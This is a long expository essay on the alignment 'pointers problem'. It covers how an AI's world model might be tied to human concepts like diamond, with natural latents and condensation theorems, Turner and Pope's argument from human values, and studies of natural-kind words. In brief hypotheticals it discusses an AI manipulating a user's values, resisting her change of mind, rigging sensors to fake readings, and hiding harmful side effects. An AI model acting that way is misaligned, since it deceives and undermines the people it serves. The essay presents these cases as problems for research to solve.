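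An AI that models only the ten links has no variable for depression. It shouldn't try to convince people that depression is cured, nor should it fall back on the cruder human model. Wentworth would have it find the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski thinks this is nearly right, but there may be no good translation, in which case he would want the AI to recognize the failure instead of acting on the best translation it can find.

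Demski asks what would lead a person to trust an AI's judgment. Someone whose model of the world includes a variable for depression need not think she is the best judge of it. She might defer to a psychiatrist who had won a Nobel Prize for a new theory of depression. Demski wants AIs to use models that, according to people's own beliefs, track the things those people care about.

The stone shows how this can work with ordinary probabilities. Suppose the person believes that her assistant identifies both diamond and glass correctly 99 percent of the time, and that its errors are unrelated to sparkle. When it reports that the dull stone is a diamond, her odds that it is one rise from 1:7 to 99:7, a probability of about 0.93. Given her beliefs, she should follow the assistant, so an assistant would lose little by using her beliefs along with her utility function.

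The assistant's report should match the stone. If the assistant aimed to match her opinion instead, it would have a reason to fool her. But the 99 percent is also her opinion, and if the assistant is much less reliable than she thinks, the method gives its reports too much weight. Demski expects her to examine the assistant's design as well as its record, which helps only as far as she understands the design. He also wants an AI to use the beliefs people would endorse on reflection rather than copy their current ones, but nobody has written down those reflective beliefs either.

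Wentworth agreed that a fully satisfactory solution has to answer such questions. But he disagreed that a general method for finding correspondences is unlikely, and thought one could exist if it were allowed to return an error rather than a wrong answer for cases like ghosts. Such a method would do less than Demski wants, but it would be enough for a diamond maximizer whose programmers already agreed on what to count.

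Even a correct translation of a person's values leaves an AI with a reason to change them. If it could persuade her to prefer glass to diamonds, her values would be much easier to satisfy. Demski considers having the AI serve her values as they are at each moment, which would remove the incentive to persuade her but give the AI a goal that keeps changing. Tying the goal to the values she held on the day she switched the AI on would make it stable, but the AI might then resist her when she changed her mind.

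Another commenter doubted that people have a single set of true values to translate. The fractions 22/7 and 355/113 both approximate π, and the better choice depends on whether one wants simplicity or precision. Descriptions of human values might differ in the same way, but without an exact value that they all approximate. Wentworth answered with the example of a robot whose designer wrote a utility function into it. Some descriptions of the robot's circuits might assign it other goals, but "the function its designer wrote" still refers to one thing. The reply shows that a phrase can refer to one specific function even when the system can be described in many ways, but it doesn't establish that people resemble the robot, since nobody wrote a function into them.

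### Finding a concept and caring about it

One commenter objected that the post conflates two problems. The commenter argued that a very capable AI would understand English, so people could pick out the right variable by describing it in a sentence. Getting the AI to care about that variable would be a separate problem of motivation. An alien might understand human happiness perfectly after a long conversation and still be indifferent to it, which would be a very different difficulty from not knowing what a belief in ghosts refers to.

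Wentworth replied that a suitable variable somewhere in the AI does not count as a pointer unless the designers can specify it. An AI rewarded whenever its user presses a button may understand exactly what she means when she asks for a fusion generator, but still deliver a design with side effects that she notices only after pressing the button. On his account, the pointers problem is solved once people have specified what they mean well enough that an AI following the specification would do it, and making an AI follow specifications is a separate task.

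The commenter was right to separate motivation from specification. The diamond maximizer's programmers can set its utility function directly, so motivating it takes no extra work, but they still can't say which part of its model represents diamond. The two are harder to separate in a trained system because, as the commenter also pointed out, what counts as a specification depends on how the system acquires its goals, whether from commands, labeled examples or changes to its internal parts.

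Another reader questioned whether a sentence would be enough even to find the concept. Physicists have used words like "gravity" for quite different ideas in successive theories. An AI's concept of a fusion generator might likewise include only what makes fusion efficient, while the user's also includes safety.

### Souls and other crude concepts

A later post, *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, begins with an 18th-century altruist who asks whether animals have souls because he is deciding whether to eat meat. A helpful person today could explain modern ideas about welfare and moral status, but the altruist might leave before she finished. She could instead answer "yes" or "no" based on what he seems to want to know, and correct his concepts later if he asks for more.

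The post is mainly about an AI whose concepts are similarly crude. Training makes a system's representations only as accurate as its training task requires. A system trained only to sort gemstones by appearance, for example, might have a concept of diamond that also covers moissanite. If researchers located a system's concept of what people value and made it the target of the system's planning, the plans would be no better than the concept. The post suggests adjusting the target throughout training, so that the system has a reason to refine the concept as it becomes more capable. This requires the designers to have a good specification already, and a poor one would be risky.

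In the discussion, one reader objected that moral status is about as confused a concept as the soul, so translating the altruist's question might only replace one unclear term with another. Another argued that today's concepts seem to fit the world fairly well, since fundamental changes in science have become rarer even though far more people work in it. That reader added that a language model would also learn the concepts that don't fit, just as it learns what people believe about vampires.

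The reply was that successful prediction doesn't show whether an ontology is right, and that physicists were very satisfied with theirs in the late 19th century, shortly before it was overturned. The optimist has the better case for diamond, because the physics of its bonds is so well tested. The reply is stronger for consciousness and ethics, where people agree less about what would count as a test.

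Another suggestion was to hedge among several possible targets by maximizing the sum of the logarithms of their scores. Logarithms grow slowly, so a huge score on one target can't make up for a near-zero score on another. The agent that was 99 percent sure its goal was diamonds made only fake readings when it averaged the scores. If it instead adds the logarithms, weighting each by the probability of that target, it does best by spending 99 percent of its resources on diamonds. It then makes 990 of the 1,000 diamonds it could have made, along with about ten million fake readings.

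The commenter who proposed this doubted it would be practical, because any uncertainty about the target might multiply into more possibilities than an AI could track. Another commenter replied that an agent capable of planning already handles an exponential number of plans.

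## When two world models share a concept

The pointers problem would be much easier if a helper's model already contained the concepts its user thinks in. Some evidence suggests that different minds form the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, that neural networks seem to contain a lot of structure people can interpret, and that engineers can graft together parts of separately trained networks. An earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, quantifies the first point. One-megabyte images can be sorted into dogs and everything else in 2 to the power of 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways, so a learner that treated every sorting as a real possibility would need about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ labeled images. People usually need one to five. They must therefore have noticed most of what makes dogs a kind before they heard the word, and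 the people who taught them the word must have noticed it too.

None of this guarantees that two particular models will share a concept. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine emphasized that models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal structures. The programs AIXI considers are an example. Wentworth and Lorell therefore ask when one agent can be sure that its concept will translate into another agent's terms, whatever those terms are.

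### Two conditions on a latent variable

Alice and Bob each have a model of two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They give the same probability to everything they might observe there, but Alice explains those observations with a latent variable A and Bob with a latent variable B.

The first condition is mediation. Once Alice knows the value of A, neither part tells her anything more about the other:

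P(x₁, x₂ | A) = P(x₁ | A) · P(x₂ | A)

The second is redundancy. She can work out A from either part alone, so there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The usual example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed box. A thermometer gives the same reading in any corner, and someone who knows the temperature learns nothing about the positions of the molecules in one corner from the exact positions of those in another.

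Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' latents satisfy mediation, since a good model should explain why the parts go together. They then prove that Alice can guarantee that her latent A is a function of Bob's latent B, for any B he might use, if and only if A also satisfies redundancy.

### Why the theorem holds

Suppose Bob's latent B has the value b. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. By redundancy, they are also always equal. Let p be the probability, given b, that they have some particular value. The probability that both have it is p, because they are equal, and p · p, because they are independent. So p = p², and p is 0 or 1. Each value of B therefore allows only one value of A. Wentworth and Lorell describe the same argument as a flow of information. Any information found in both X₁ and X₂ must have passed through B, so B must contain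 it.

For the other direction, Bob can use X₁ as his latent. X₁ satisfies mediation trivially, because someone who already knows X₁ can't learn anything more about it from X₂. If A is a function of every latent Bob could choose, it must be a function of X₁ and, by the same reasoning, of X₂. This is the redundancy condition. If both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other, so the two contain the same information under different labels.

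Real cases satisfy the conditions only approximately, so the theorem comes with an error bound:

H(A | B) ≤ ε_med + 2 · ε_red

H(A | B) is the conditional entropy, the average number of bits needed to state A to someone who knows B. ε_med measures how much dependence between the parts B leaves unexplained, and ε_red is the most uncertainty about A that remains when either part is known. The proof starts from Bob's model, which has error ε_med, and attaches one copy of A to each part, adding at most ε_red of error per copy. The resulting model treats the two copies as independent given B. Because both copies are the same variable, the error in treating them as independent equals H(A | B).

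### Two batches of coin flips

Alice has a coin that lands heads with probability 0.3 or 0.7, and she considers the two equally likely. She flips it in two batches of 1,000. The batches are strongly dependent, because seeing 700 heads in the first leads her to expect about 700 in the second. Once she knows the bias, the first batch gives her no more information about the second, so mediation holds exactly.

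Redundancy holds almost exactly. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 0.7 by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3. A typical batch from the 0.7 coin has 700 heads and 300 tails, which gives odds of (7/3)⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁷ to 1. The 0.3 coin gives 500 or more heads in about six of every 10⁴⁰ batches. On average, a batch leaves about 2 × 10⁻³⁹ bits of uncertainty about the bias, so the bound for any latent that explains the dependence is about 4 × 10⁻³⁹ bits.

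Suppose Bob has never thought about bias and predicts the second batch from the number of heads in the first. His count also satisfies mediation, since the order of the flips doesn't matter. His latent determines Alice's, because a count above 500 means 0.7, but hers doesn't determine his. His count contains about 6.9 bits and her latent only one, and nobody could recover his exact count from the bias or from the second batch. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the dependence, so every other variable that explains it also determines the natural latent.

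If the parts are three single flips instead of two long batches, there is no natural latent, because one flip gives too little information about the bias. The range of possible biases also matters. In Wentworth and Lorell's own example, the bias can be anything from 0 to 1, and the shared concept is whether heads or tails came up more often. Seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this, mostly because of coins that are nearly fair. The theorem's bound is about 0.12 bits.

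The exact value of such a bias is harder to share. According to *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), someone who has seen one long batch can gain about half a bit more information from the other, however long the batches are, because doubling the data halves the variance of the estimate. This limit does not apply to the coin with only two possible biases. That is encouraging for diamond, since materials mostly come in distinct kinds.

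Exact natural latents hardly ever exist outside idealized examples. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) describes two identical random bits. If there is a 1 percent chance that a fresh random bit replaces the second one, the two still share 0.955 bits of mutual information, but two observers who each see one bit can no longer calculate anything informative that they are certain to agree on. Nearly all applications of the theorem therefore have to use its approximate version.

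### Two halves of a stone

Suppose a stone is either diamond or moissanite, and a laboratory takes an X-ray pattern of each half. The pattern depends on how the atoms are arranged, so the pattern from either half is enough to identify the material.

The material doesn't explain everything the two halves have in common. They also share a temperature, the orientation of the crystal lattice and perhaps some impurities, so a natural latent over the halves would have to include these too. But the proof uses mediation only for Bob's latent. The programmer's concept therefore only has to be readable from each half, while the agent's variables have to account for whatever the halves have in common. A comment on the LessWrong version of *Natural Latents* makes this point about people and AI systems in general.

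This helps a programmer facing unfamiliar physics. Suppose an agent adopts a theory with no nuclei or electrons but still predicts the same X-ray patterns as she does. If its new variables explain the connection between the halves, they must also determine whether the stone is diamond. AIXI-atomic's utility function returned zero when atoms disappeared from the model, but under these conditions the model would still contain the information it needed, in a different form. Wentworth and Lorell hope that scientists could use the same test to check whether a concept will carry over to the next theory.

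The argument also suggests how to find the translation. The programmer sets the agent's variable to some value b, has the model generate X-ray patterns of half a stone, and applies her usual test f₁ to them. If nearly all the patterns pass, b means diamond. With unlimited computing power, she could do this for every value and then apply the resulting dictionary to stones in distant galaxies that nobody will ever X-ray. This would be a form of utility rebinding that doesn't require guessing how the new theory represents carbon.

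It works only if she picks the right variable. The stone's structure explains why the two patterns match, but so does a variable for what the X-ray machines are going to report. The two variables agree as long as the machines are accurate. If the agent has rigged both machines to show diamond, the second variable will still be "diamond" even if the stone is glass. This is the which-link problem again, and the theorem doesn't solve it, because it applies to any variable that accounts for the observations. A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* raises the same difficulty about goodness: "seems good but is actually bad" may be as natural a concept as "good," so a search for "good" in a model might find the other concept instead. The commenter suspects that the problem will be easy to solve for diamond and much harder for human values.

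The choice of observations also limits what she can find. If X₁ and X₂ were photographs, she couldn't distinguish diamond from moissanite in either, and the theorem would guarantee only a concept like "clear, sparkling stone." The comment about people and AI systems ends with this worry, since people often care about things that ordinary sensor readings don't determine.

### When the agents' predictions differ

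The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about the two parts. They may disagree about everything else, so a programmer could choose measurements on which old and new physics agree. But two agents that learned from different data will rarely agree exactly, and it would be convenient if small differences in their predictions led to only small differences in their natural latents.

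Wentworth and Lorell found in 2024 that this is false. The example in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* is a data channel with a million-bit input and a million-bit output, but two scanners illustrate it equally well. Alice is nearly certain that both scanners are reading the same stone and will produce identical files, while Bob is nearly certain that they are reading unrelated stones. Each assigns the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in 10¹⁵.

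The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure, puts their predictions about 50 bits apart, which is tiny compared with files of a million bits. In Alice's model, the content of the file is a natural latent, with an error of about a billionth of a bit. In Bob's model, the files have nothing in common, so his natural latent, which has about the same error, is empty and differs from Alice's by a million bits.

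Several readers doubted that this matters. One compared it to neuroscientists reading a short paper that decides between two theories of the brain. This reader argued that a few bits of evidence can properly change how they divide up the whole subject, so a good theory of concepts should allow it. Another thought that a sensible agent would form separate concepts for "same stone" and "different stones" and keep a probability for each, instead of extracting one concept from the mixture. This seems right for two scanners, where the hypotheses are easy to tell apart, but it is less reassuring for an agent with new physics, because the programmer may not know its alternative hypotheses.

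Wentworth and Lorell considered using another measure of distance, or assuming that both agents approximate one true distribution. They also found a different pair of natural latents for the same example. These still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal, but the two agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the files. In July 2024 they proved a general bound for latents of this type. They call the bound mediocre because it gets looser as the number of observed parts grows, though that would hardly matter with two halves of a stone. The theorem in the 2025 paper still requires exact agreement about the observations.

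### From gases to chairs

Most of the worked examples involve gases, coins, dice and dogs. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), by a newcomer to the research, argues that the literature has too few examples and connects them too loosely to the mathematics. The post proposes testing every new result on a fixed list: balls in general and one particular ball, oranges, an enclosed gas, dogs in general and one particular dog, monogamy, and consciousness. It doesn't yet work through any of them.

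Whether a concept refers to a single thing or a category matters here. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* treats a wooden chair as a rigid body. Anyone who knows its shape can work out its position and orientation from any one of its parts, and apart from small vibrations the parts have little else in common at a given moment. That makes position and orientation a natural latent over the parts of this chair, but it doesn't identify what rocking chairs, stools and airplane seats have in common. A commenter on the test suite suspects that "chair" isn't a natural concept, because chairs are united by the fact that one person can sit on them. An agent without a body might have no use for that grouping.

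Dogs lie in between. One dog may have three legs, so the general properties of dogs can't be learned from a single animal, and the parts have to be large random groups of perhaps 1,000 dogs each. This looks circular, because forming the groups requires knowing which animals are dogs. According to the post, clustering algorithms handle this routinely. They guess which points belong together, calculate the properties of each group, use those properties to reassign the points, and repeat until nothing changes. A reader objected that choosing which properties to compare already depends on knowing what dogs are like. The reply conceded that this is a separate problem, and relied on the hope that many different choices of properties produce the same clusters.

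Diamond does well by these standards. A single crystal is enough to measure the lattice spacing, density and hardness, which barely vary between diamonds. Sorting minerals by hardness would set diamond apart from the rest, and so would sorting them by X-ray pattern. But clusters depend on what exists. The post notes that people could erase the gap between minivans and pickup trucks by building enough intermediate vehicles. A diamond maximizer would manufacture material on a much larger scale, and might fill the gaps between diamond and its neighbors if the intermediate forms were easier to make than diamond. Its designers would have to use the clusters as they are today. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* (2026), a sequel to the test suite, also stresses that latents belong to an environment. Language models learned mostly from text that people wrote, so even concepts that are natural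 in the physical world may not be natural in their training data.

In *The Plan* (2025), his yearly progress report, Wentworth calls natural latents a major foothold on the problem of abstraction, and arguably the only rigorous one so far. He says that he and Lorell shifted their main focus during 2025 to looking for the next foothold. A critic in the comments argued that the theory was "overly simplistic and probably basically useless" because it had jumped from a few examples to a general account. The critic compared this to the mistake Francis Bacon accused the Aristotelians of making, and wanted researchers to study particular words in detail first and generalize slowly. Another commenter guessed that at least 10,000 people had contributed as much to our understanding of concepts, but the critic thought that figure was far too high.

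The objection is serious for a general theory of concepts, but it matters less for diamond, which resembles the examples the theory handles best. A theory that covered only gases, crystals and rigid bodies would still help the programmers of a diamond maximizer.

### Sorting information into separate concepts

A natural latent over two halves of a stone mixes the material with its temperature and orientation. Condensation, a theory Sam Eisenstat published in 2025, aims to separate them. It starts with any number of observations and allows each subset of them a latent variable, which holds information that feeds into exactly those observations. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) explains how the theory scores a model. For each group of observations, the theory adds up the information in every variable that feeds into at least one of them.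 The total can never be less than the information in the observations, and a good model keeps it close to that minimum for every group at once.

Suppose the readings from two halves of a stone share 1 bit, the material, and each half's reading contains 3 more bits of its own. A reading from an unrelated stone contains 4 bits. One model stores the shared bit in a variable that affects both halves' readings, and stores everything else in variables that each affect only one reading. Another model stores all 11 bits in one variable that affects all three readings.

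| Readings | Information in them | Sorted model | Single variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 4 bits | 4 | 11 |
| Both halves | 7 bits | 7 | 11 |
| All three | 11 bits | 11 | 11 |

Both models compress the full set of readings equally well, but only the sorted model lets someone ask about one half without unpacking everything. Demski, in *Condensation and Relevance* (2026), compares this to the difference between compressing a vapor and letting it form droplets.

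Eisenstat proves that if two models both reach the minimum for every group, their concepts match. Each variable, together with the broader variables above it, determines its counterpart in the other model, and vice versa. Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement between natural latents is a special case with a single variable above all the observations.

Given readings from many stones, condensation could put what all diamonds have in common into one variable and the temperature of a particular stone into another. This separation is much closer to what a diamond maximizer needs, and to Arbital's hoped-for list of categories in a transparent prior. Wentworth says that natural latents can also separate some concepts, by comparing different parts of a system, but condensation has the separation built in.

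The match is less exact when the scores are only close to the minimum. Some of the information about a concept may then be in neighboring variables, and Eisenstat's general theorem recovers the concept from a somewhat larger set of variables. Tiny mixtures are a problem for condensation too. Gillen and Chiang show how to turn any approximate natural latent into an approximate condensation with about twice the error, so the two scanners also produce two very good condensations that disagree by a million bits.

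### Using a shared concept

Under the theorem, Bob's variables determine Alice's concept in the sense that a function from one to the other exists, but that function may be hard to compute. If Bob stored the bias of the coin in encrypted form, his latent would still determine hers, but she couldn't read it without the key. The thought experiment avoids this obstacle by assuming an unlimited computer, but any real system would face it. In *The Plan*, Wentworth acknowledges that the theory specifies what information a model must contain much more fully than how the model will represent it. The theory may also identify the variables that belong in a law, such as the temperature and pressure of a gas, without supplying the law that connects them.

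Wentworth's plan is to understand an AI system's concepts well enough to pick a good target among them, and then redirect the system's planning toward it. One commenter doubted that minds have a place where anyone could insert a new goal, since people's values are spread across habits, principles and feelings. Changing those values precisely, on this view, might be as hard as building a new mind. Another commenter replied that people can make good plans for goals they don't have by imagining that they have them, so the planning machinery must be fairly general. The first commenter accepted this for a short task, such as ten minutes of work on a math problem, but not for a lifelong ambition.

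The diamond maximizer's programmers can specify its goal directly because they write its utility function. But that function has to return the amount of diamond in the whole universe, whereas the theorem concerns one variable over two parts that somebody has already picked out. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob can agree on some way to divide up what they observe. The programmer can divide up a stone on a laboratory bench herself, but for the rest of the universe she would need a rule that finds every piece of matter worth testing in a model whose physics she doesn't know.

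## People who value diamonds as evidence that the problem is solvable

Many people want diamonds, although no programmer worked out how their brains would represent carbon. In July 2022, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope based an argument on this fact in an essay about how to do alignment research. Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley and Pope a doctoral student at Oregon State University, according to *The heritability of human values*, a critique of their wider theory of how values form. When a researcher was worried about a problem, Pope would habitually ask how people cope with it. Turner wrote the essay to recommend that habit and used the diamond maximizer as his main example.

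### From existing minds to a mechanism

The argument starts from the premise that some people value real diamonds. Some chain of causes, running through their genes, brains and experiences, produced that attachment, so there must be an explanation for it, even if nobody knows it yet. Researchers who found that explanation would know at least one way for a mind to come to value an object outside itself.

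Nothing comparable guarantees that AIXI could be made to value diamonds. Nobody has seen such an agent, and the problem of designing one may have no compact solution. Turner and Pope conclude that researchers should look first at minds that already have the property they want.

They imagine an alien whose civilization solved the alignment problem by training computers made of protein, which stand for people. The alien remembers only something about crude reward signals, such as a circuit that responds to a certain carbohydrate, and it can't promise that the method works at higher levels of intelligence. But it leaves behind a few billion of the computers for anyone who wants to study them, and many alignment researchers would surely make studying them their top priority.

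The essay also criticizes Arbital's article for going straight from an AI that should care about a simple material to AIXI-tl, Turing machines and utility functions. Turner compares this, with admitted exaggeration, to telling a friend that you have lost your phone and having the friend suggest an exact latitude and longitude. The phone could be there, but the friend has no reason to pick that spot. Turner grants that utility functions protect an agent from certain kinds of exploitation, which is some evidence for thinking in terms of them, but he considers it far too little to justify such a specific question. He also expects the first generally intelligent AI systems to acquire their values much more like a person does over a lifetime than like AIXI would.

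Some readers defended the use of AIXI. One thought that a technique for keeping AIXI-tl's goal attached to diamonds might carry over to other designs, and that researchers sometimes need a formal model to play with. Another pointed out that computer scientists learn a lot about real computers by studying imaginary ones with infinite memory. After further discussion with a critic, Turner added a note narrowing his claim. He said the article's step from diamonds to AIXI-tl lacked evidence, but he did not rule out good reasons to study ontology identification in AIXI-tl.

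The narrower charge seems fair, but it doesn't refute the results about AIXI. The example of the diamonds hidden behind a wall still shows that accurate prediction alone doesn't tie a goal to diamonds, whether the input comes from AIXI's camera or a person's eyes. If people do value things they will never see, something besides prediction must explain it, and the AIXI analysis helps researchers work out what to look for.

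### What genes can specify

Turner had argued six days earlier, in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, that evolution didn't simply wire people's values into their brains. On his account, genes face the same obstacle as the diamond maximizer's programmer, because they are in place before the brain has learned anything, and a person's concept of death, for example, doesn't form at a predictable location among the neurons. Genes therefore can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear.

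Sensory signals are easier to use because they enter the brain at predictable places. Genes could build a circuit that takes input from the retina, responds to cute faces and triggers a reward, much as a programmer could reward AIXI for pictures of diamonds.

Turner says at least one of three things must be true. Evolution may have located learned concepts by a method that people could also use on AI systems. It may have done so by a method that people can't copy. Or genes may be unable to directly specify most of the concepts a person learns, in which case simple built-in rewards and a general learning process must produce most human values. Turner believes the third. If he is right, minds can come to value things in the world without anybody first finding those things in a finished world model.

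Turner considers how evolution might have done this anyway. If the concept of a person always formed in the same position relative to the visual areas of the brain, a built-in circuit could detect it there. But the brains of people born blind are organized very differently, so the circuit would miss it, and blind people care about others too. Turner at first gave less than a 4 percent chance that evolution had found some other way to detect thoughts about people. After talking with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he raised his estimate that genes have access to several such mental events to about 8 percent. He later lowered it to 3 percent, partly because of a 1950s critique of explanations that call behavior innate. The critique used the example of pecking in chicks, which seems inborn but develops from movements they make inside the egg.

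Chicks are also a good counterexample. A chick has an inborn circuit that responds to any large moving thing nearby, which is usually a parent. As the chick follows this thing, its brain learns to recognize the parent, and the learned concept gradually takes over from the crude circuit. A commenter called this proxy matching and thought evolution had also used it for attraction, fear and empathy. The method can fail in a predictable way, with the chick becoming attached to a human or even a glider. Turner replied that imprinting depends on direct sensory signals, which he had never claimed were inaccessible.

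Other commenters emphasized signals from inside the body. Animals had chemical systems for hunger and danger long before they had a cortex, and the newer parts of the brain learn to predict what those systems will do. The thought of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon therefore activates the old fear response without a circuit for detecting that thought. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this more but knew of no evidence that this mechanism gives genes access to abstract concepts.

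This dispute matters less for diamonds than for parents or predators. There was little selection pressure for an innate diamond detector, so nearly everything specific to diamonds in a person's desires must be learned. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guesses that describing the brain's built-in reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. People have about 25,000 genes and 100 trillion synapses, or 4 billion synapses per gene. These counts are only rough measures of complexity, but they suggest that the part of the mechanism designers would have to copy could be much simpler than the values it produces.

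### Diamonds before carbon

The premise that some people value diamonds doesn't specify what they value about them. In the first century, the Roman author Pliny wrote in *Natural History* (1962 translation) that many people admired the colors, texture and elegance of gems so much that they thought it a crime to engrave certain kinds. They considered some gems priceless. Nobody at the time knew about carbon atoms, so nobody could have wanted diamonds for being carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

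Chemists established what diamond is made of only at the end of the 18th century. Isaac Newton had guessed that diamond could burn because, for its density, it bends light as strongly as oils and amber do. In 1772 Antoine Lavoisier used a large lens to burn diamonds in closed glass vessels. The gas they gave off turned limewater cloudy, as the gas from chalk does, but Lavoisier concluded only that diamond and charcoal could both burn.

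In *On the Nature of the Diamond* (1797), Tennant settled the question by measuring the gas. He put two and a half grains of small diamonds (about 0.8 carats) into a gold tube with a quarter of an ounce of nitre, which supplies oxygen when heated. After an hour and a half at red heat, the diamonds had disappeared. Tennant converted the carbon dioxide they had produced into chalk, released it again with acid and collected it over mercury. It took up as much space as slightly more than 10.1 ounces of water. A second trial with one and a half grains gave 6.18 ounces, equivalent to 10.3 for the larger amount. According to Lavoisier's figures, two and a half grains of charcoal should have given very nearly 10. Tennant also recovered charcoal from the gas by combining it with lime and heating it with phosphorus. He concluded that diamond "consists entirely of charcoal" and differs from ordinary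 charcoal only in being crystallized.

Other chemists needed more persuading. *On the Quantity of Carbon in Carbonic Acid*, presented to the Royal Society in 1807, praised Tennant's work but repeated the measurements because published estimates still differed widely. A later paper, *Some experiments on the combustion of the diamond and other carbonaceous substances*, noted that people kept proposing chemical differences between diamond and charcoal despite many accurate experiments.

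Tennant's discovery did not lead people to treasure charcoal or throw away their diamonds. This appears to support Turner and Pope, since a human value survived a change in chemical theory, whereas the discovery of the nucleus ruined AIXI-atomic's goal. But someone who wants a hard, sparkling stone has a goal that was never defined by chemistry, so nothing in it needed redefining. Her goal is closer to a definition of diamond by its causes and effects than to Yudkowsky's count of carbon bonds.

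### Stones with the same atoms

Laboratory-grown diamonds are a cleaner test of whether people value the material. They have the same composition and structure as mined ones, and in 2018 the US Federal Trade Commission removed the word "natural" from the definition of diamond in its guides for the jewelry trade. A diamond maximizer would have no preference between the two, but many buyers do, and laboratory-grown stones generally sell for far less than mined stones of similar size and quality.

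A reader of Turner and Pope's essay made a related objection: they knew of nobody who valued diamonds for their chemical makeup, and thought marketing and monopoly had turned diamonds into symbols of wealth. If so, the example shows how sellers can manipulate people's desires. Turner answered that he himself felt weakly attracted to the idea of acquiring diamonds. Another defender said the argument would work equally well with dogs or other people.

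The preference for mined stones provides some support for the first premise. A buyer who insists on one cares where it came from, which she can't see by looking at it. Her goal seems to concern something beyond her senses, like the diamonds behind AIXI's wall. But she may really want the resale price or her friends' admiration, both of which she can observe. A more convincing case would be a buyer who paid extra for a mined stone knowing that nobody, including herself, could ever find out which kind she had received. Wentworth's example of customers who pay to have their names etched on a departing spacecraft comes closer to this.

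So the premise holds up if it means that people value things outside their own minds, but it is much weaker if it means that they value diamond as defined in the thought experiment.

### What people count as water

Psychologists have studied a similar question about words for natural materials. On one view, people believe that each material has a hidden essence and apply its name to whatever has that essence. Barbara Malt (1994) tested a strong version of this view in *Water Is Not H2O*, which reports four experiments with 159 undergraduates. The students estimated how much H₂O was in various liquids, including some that people call water and some that they don't.

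The estimates of H₂O content did not explain well which liquids people call water. *Water is and is not H2O*, by Tobia, Newman and Knobe, reports that students judged tea to be 91 percent H₂O and salt water only 83 percent, yet people call only salt water "water". Malt found signs that a liquid's use, location and source also affect what people call it. Her result resembles the jewelry buyer's preference, since a mined diamond differs from a laboratory-grown one only in its source.

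Tobia and colleagues asked people about Twin Earth, the philosopher Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a liquid that looks, tastes and quenches thirst just like water but has a different chemical composition. Philosophers have usually said that it isn't water. The researchers recruited 600 people online, and each read a story about water, gold or tigers. In half of the stories the unfamiliar thing looked like the ordinary one, and in the other half its appearance differed too. Readers then chose whether the thing belonged to the kind, did not belong, or belonged in one sense but ultimately, in another sense, did not. The table shows the choices of those who read about a perfect lookalike and passed two comprehension checks.

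| Lookalike of | Yes in one sense, no in another | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tigers | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Water | 54% | 21% | 25% |

When the appearance also differed, 69 to 81 percent chose a plain no. Appearance therefore affects people's judgments even when they know the composition is wrong.

In a second experiment, 182 people rated two statements separately from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). For lookalikes, the average was 4.73 for the statement that "there's a sense in which" the thing belongs to the kind and 4.39 for the statement that in another sense it truly doesn't, both a little above the midpoint of 4. Averages like these could come from different people agreeing with different statements, but a substantial number of participants agreed with both.

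The researchers excluded about a third of the participants in the first experiment for failing a comprehension check, although the effect of appearance was still present, but weaker, when they were included. Neither experiment involved diamonds, and both tested what people call things rather than what they want. But if people's concept of diamond works like their concept of gold, a crystal that perfectly imitated diamond would count as diamond in one sense and not in the other.

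People can use two senses because the situation often makes it clear which one applies. Tobia and colleagues expect a chemist who asks for a sample of water to care about its composition, and a mother who tells her child not to play in the water to care about its appearance. A diamond maximizer has to give each outcome one number, so its designers would have to choose a sense, or a fixed way of combining the two. Studying people who like diamonds could show the designers how an attachment forms and still leave them to make that choice.

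### Existence without instructions

A mechanism can exist even if nobody can understand or reuse it. One reader compared Turner and Pope's claim to saying that nuclear forces contain a lot of untapped energy, which is true but doesn't help an engineer build a reactor. A defender replied that people had worked hard on nuclear energy, whereas alignment researchers had barely studied how human values form. Engineers learned from birds without copying them, and eventually built aircraft that carry much heavier loads than birds can.

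Turner and Pope accept that the human mechanism may be too hard to understand, in which case researchers might do better to study simpler agents. They recommend returning to the question after each major advance in machine learning. Turner later tried to turn the general argument into a method by proposing a way to train an agent to value diamonds.

Even a complete account of how people come to value diamonds would not be enough to build a diamond maximizer. A person who wants a diamond also wants food, company and sleep, and may be content with a single ring. Nobody tries to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. People's attachment to diamonds has therefore never been tested by the search for easier substitutes that a powerful maximizer would carry out, and even without such a search, some buyers willingly switch to moissanite.

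A supporter of the essay saw differences among people as a reason for optimism. Choosing the most caring person out of a thousand takes only about 10 bits of selection, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If so little selection makes a large difference, then a designer who understood the cause might be able to make an agent care much more. This is a reasonable argument about how strong an attachment can be, but it is weaker evidence about what the attachment would do in an agent with far more power, since all thousand people have roughly human abilities.

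Contraception suggests what can happen when people gain more control over the world. A critic described earlier generations as valuing sex and children together. Once people could separate the two, many kept the sex and came to regard it as what they had valued all along. On this view, human values seem stable partly because people redescribe them after every change. Turner disagreed, arguing that the two desires probably came from different experiences of reward, so no single value had become corrupted.

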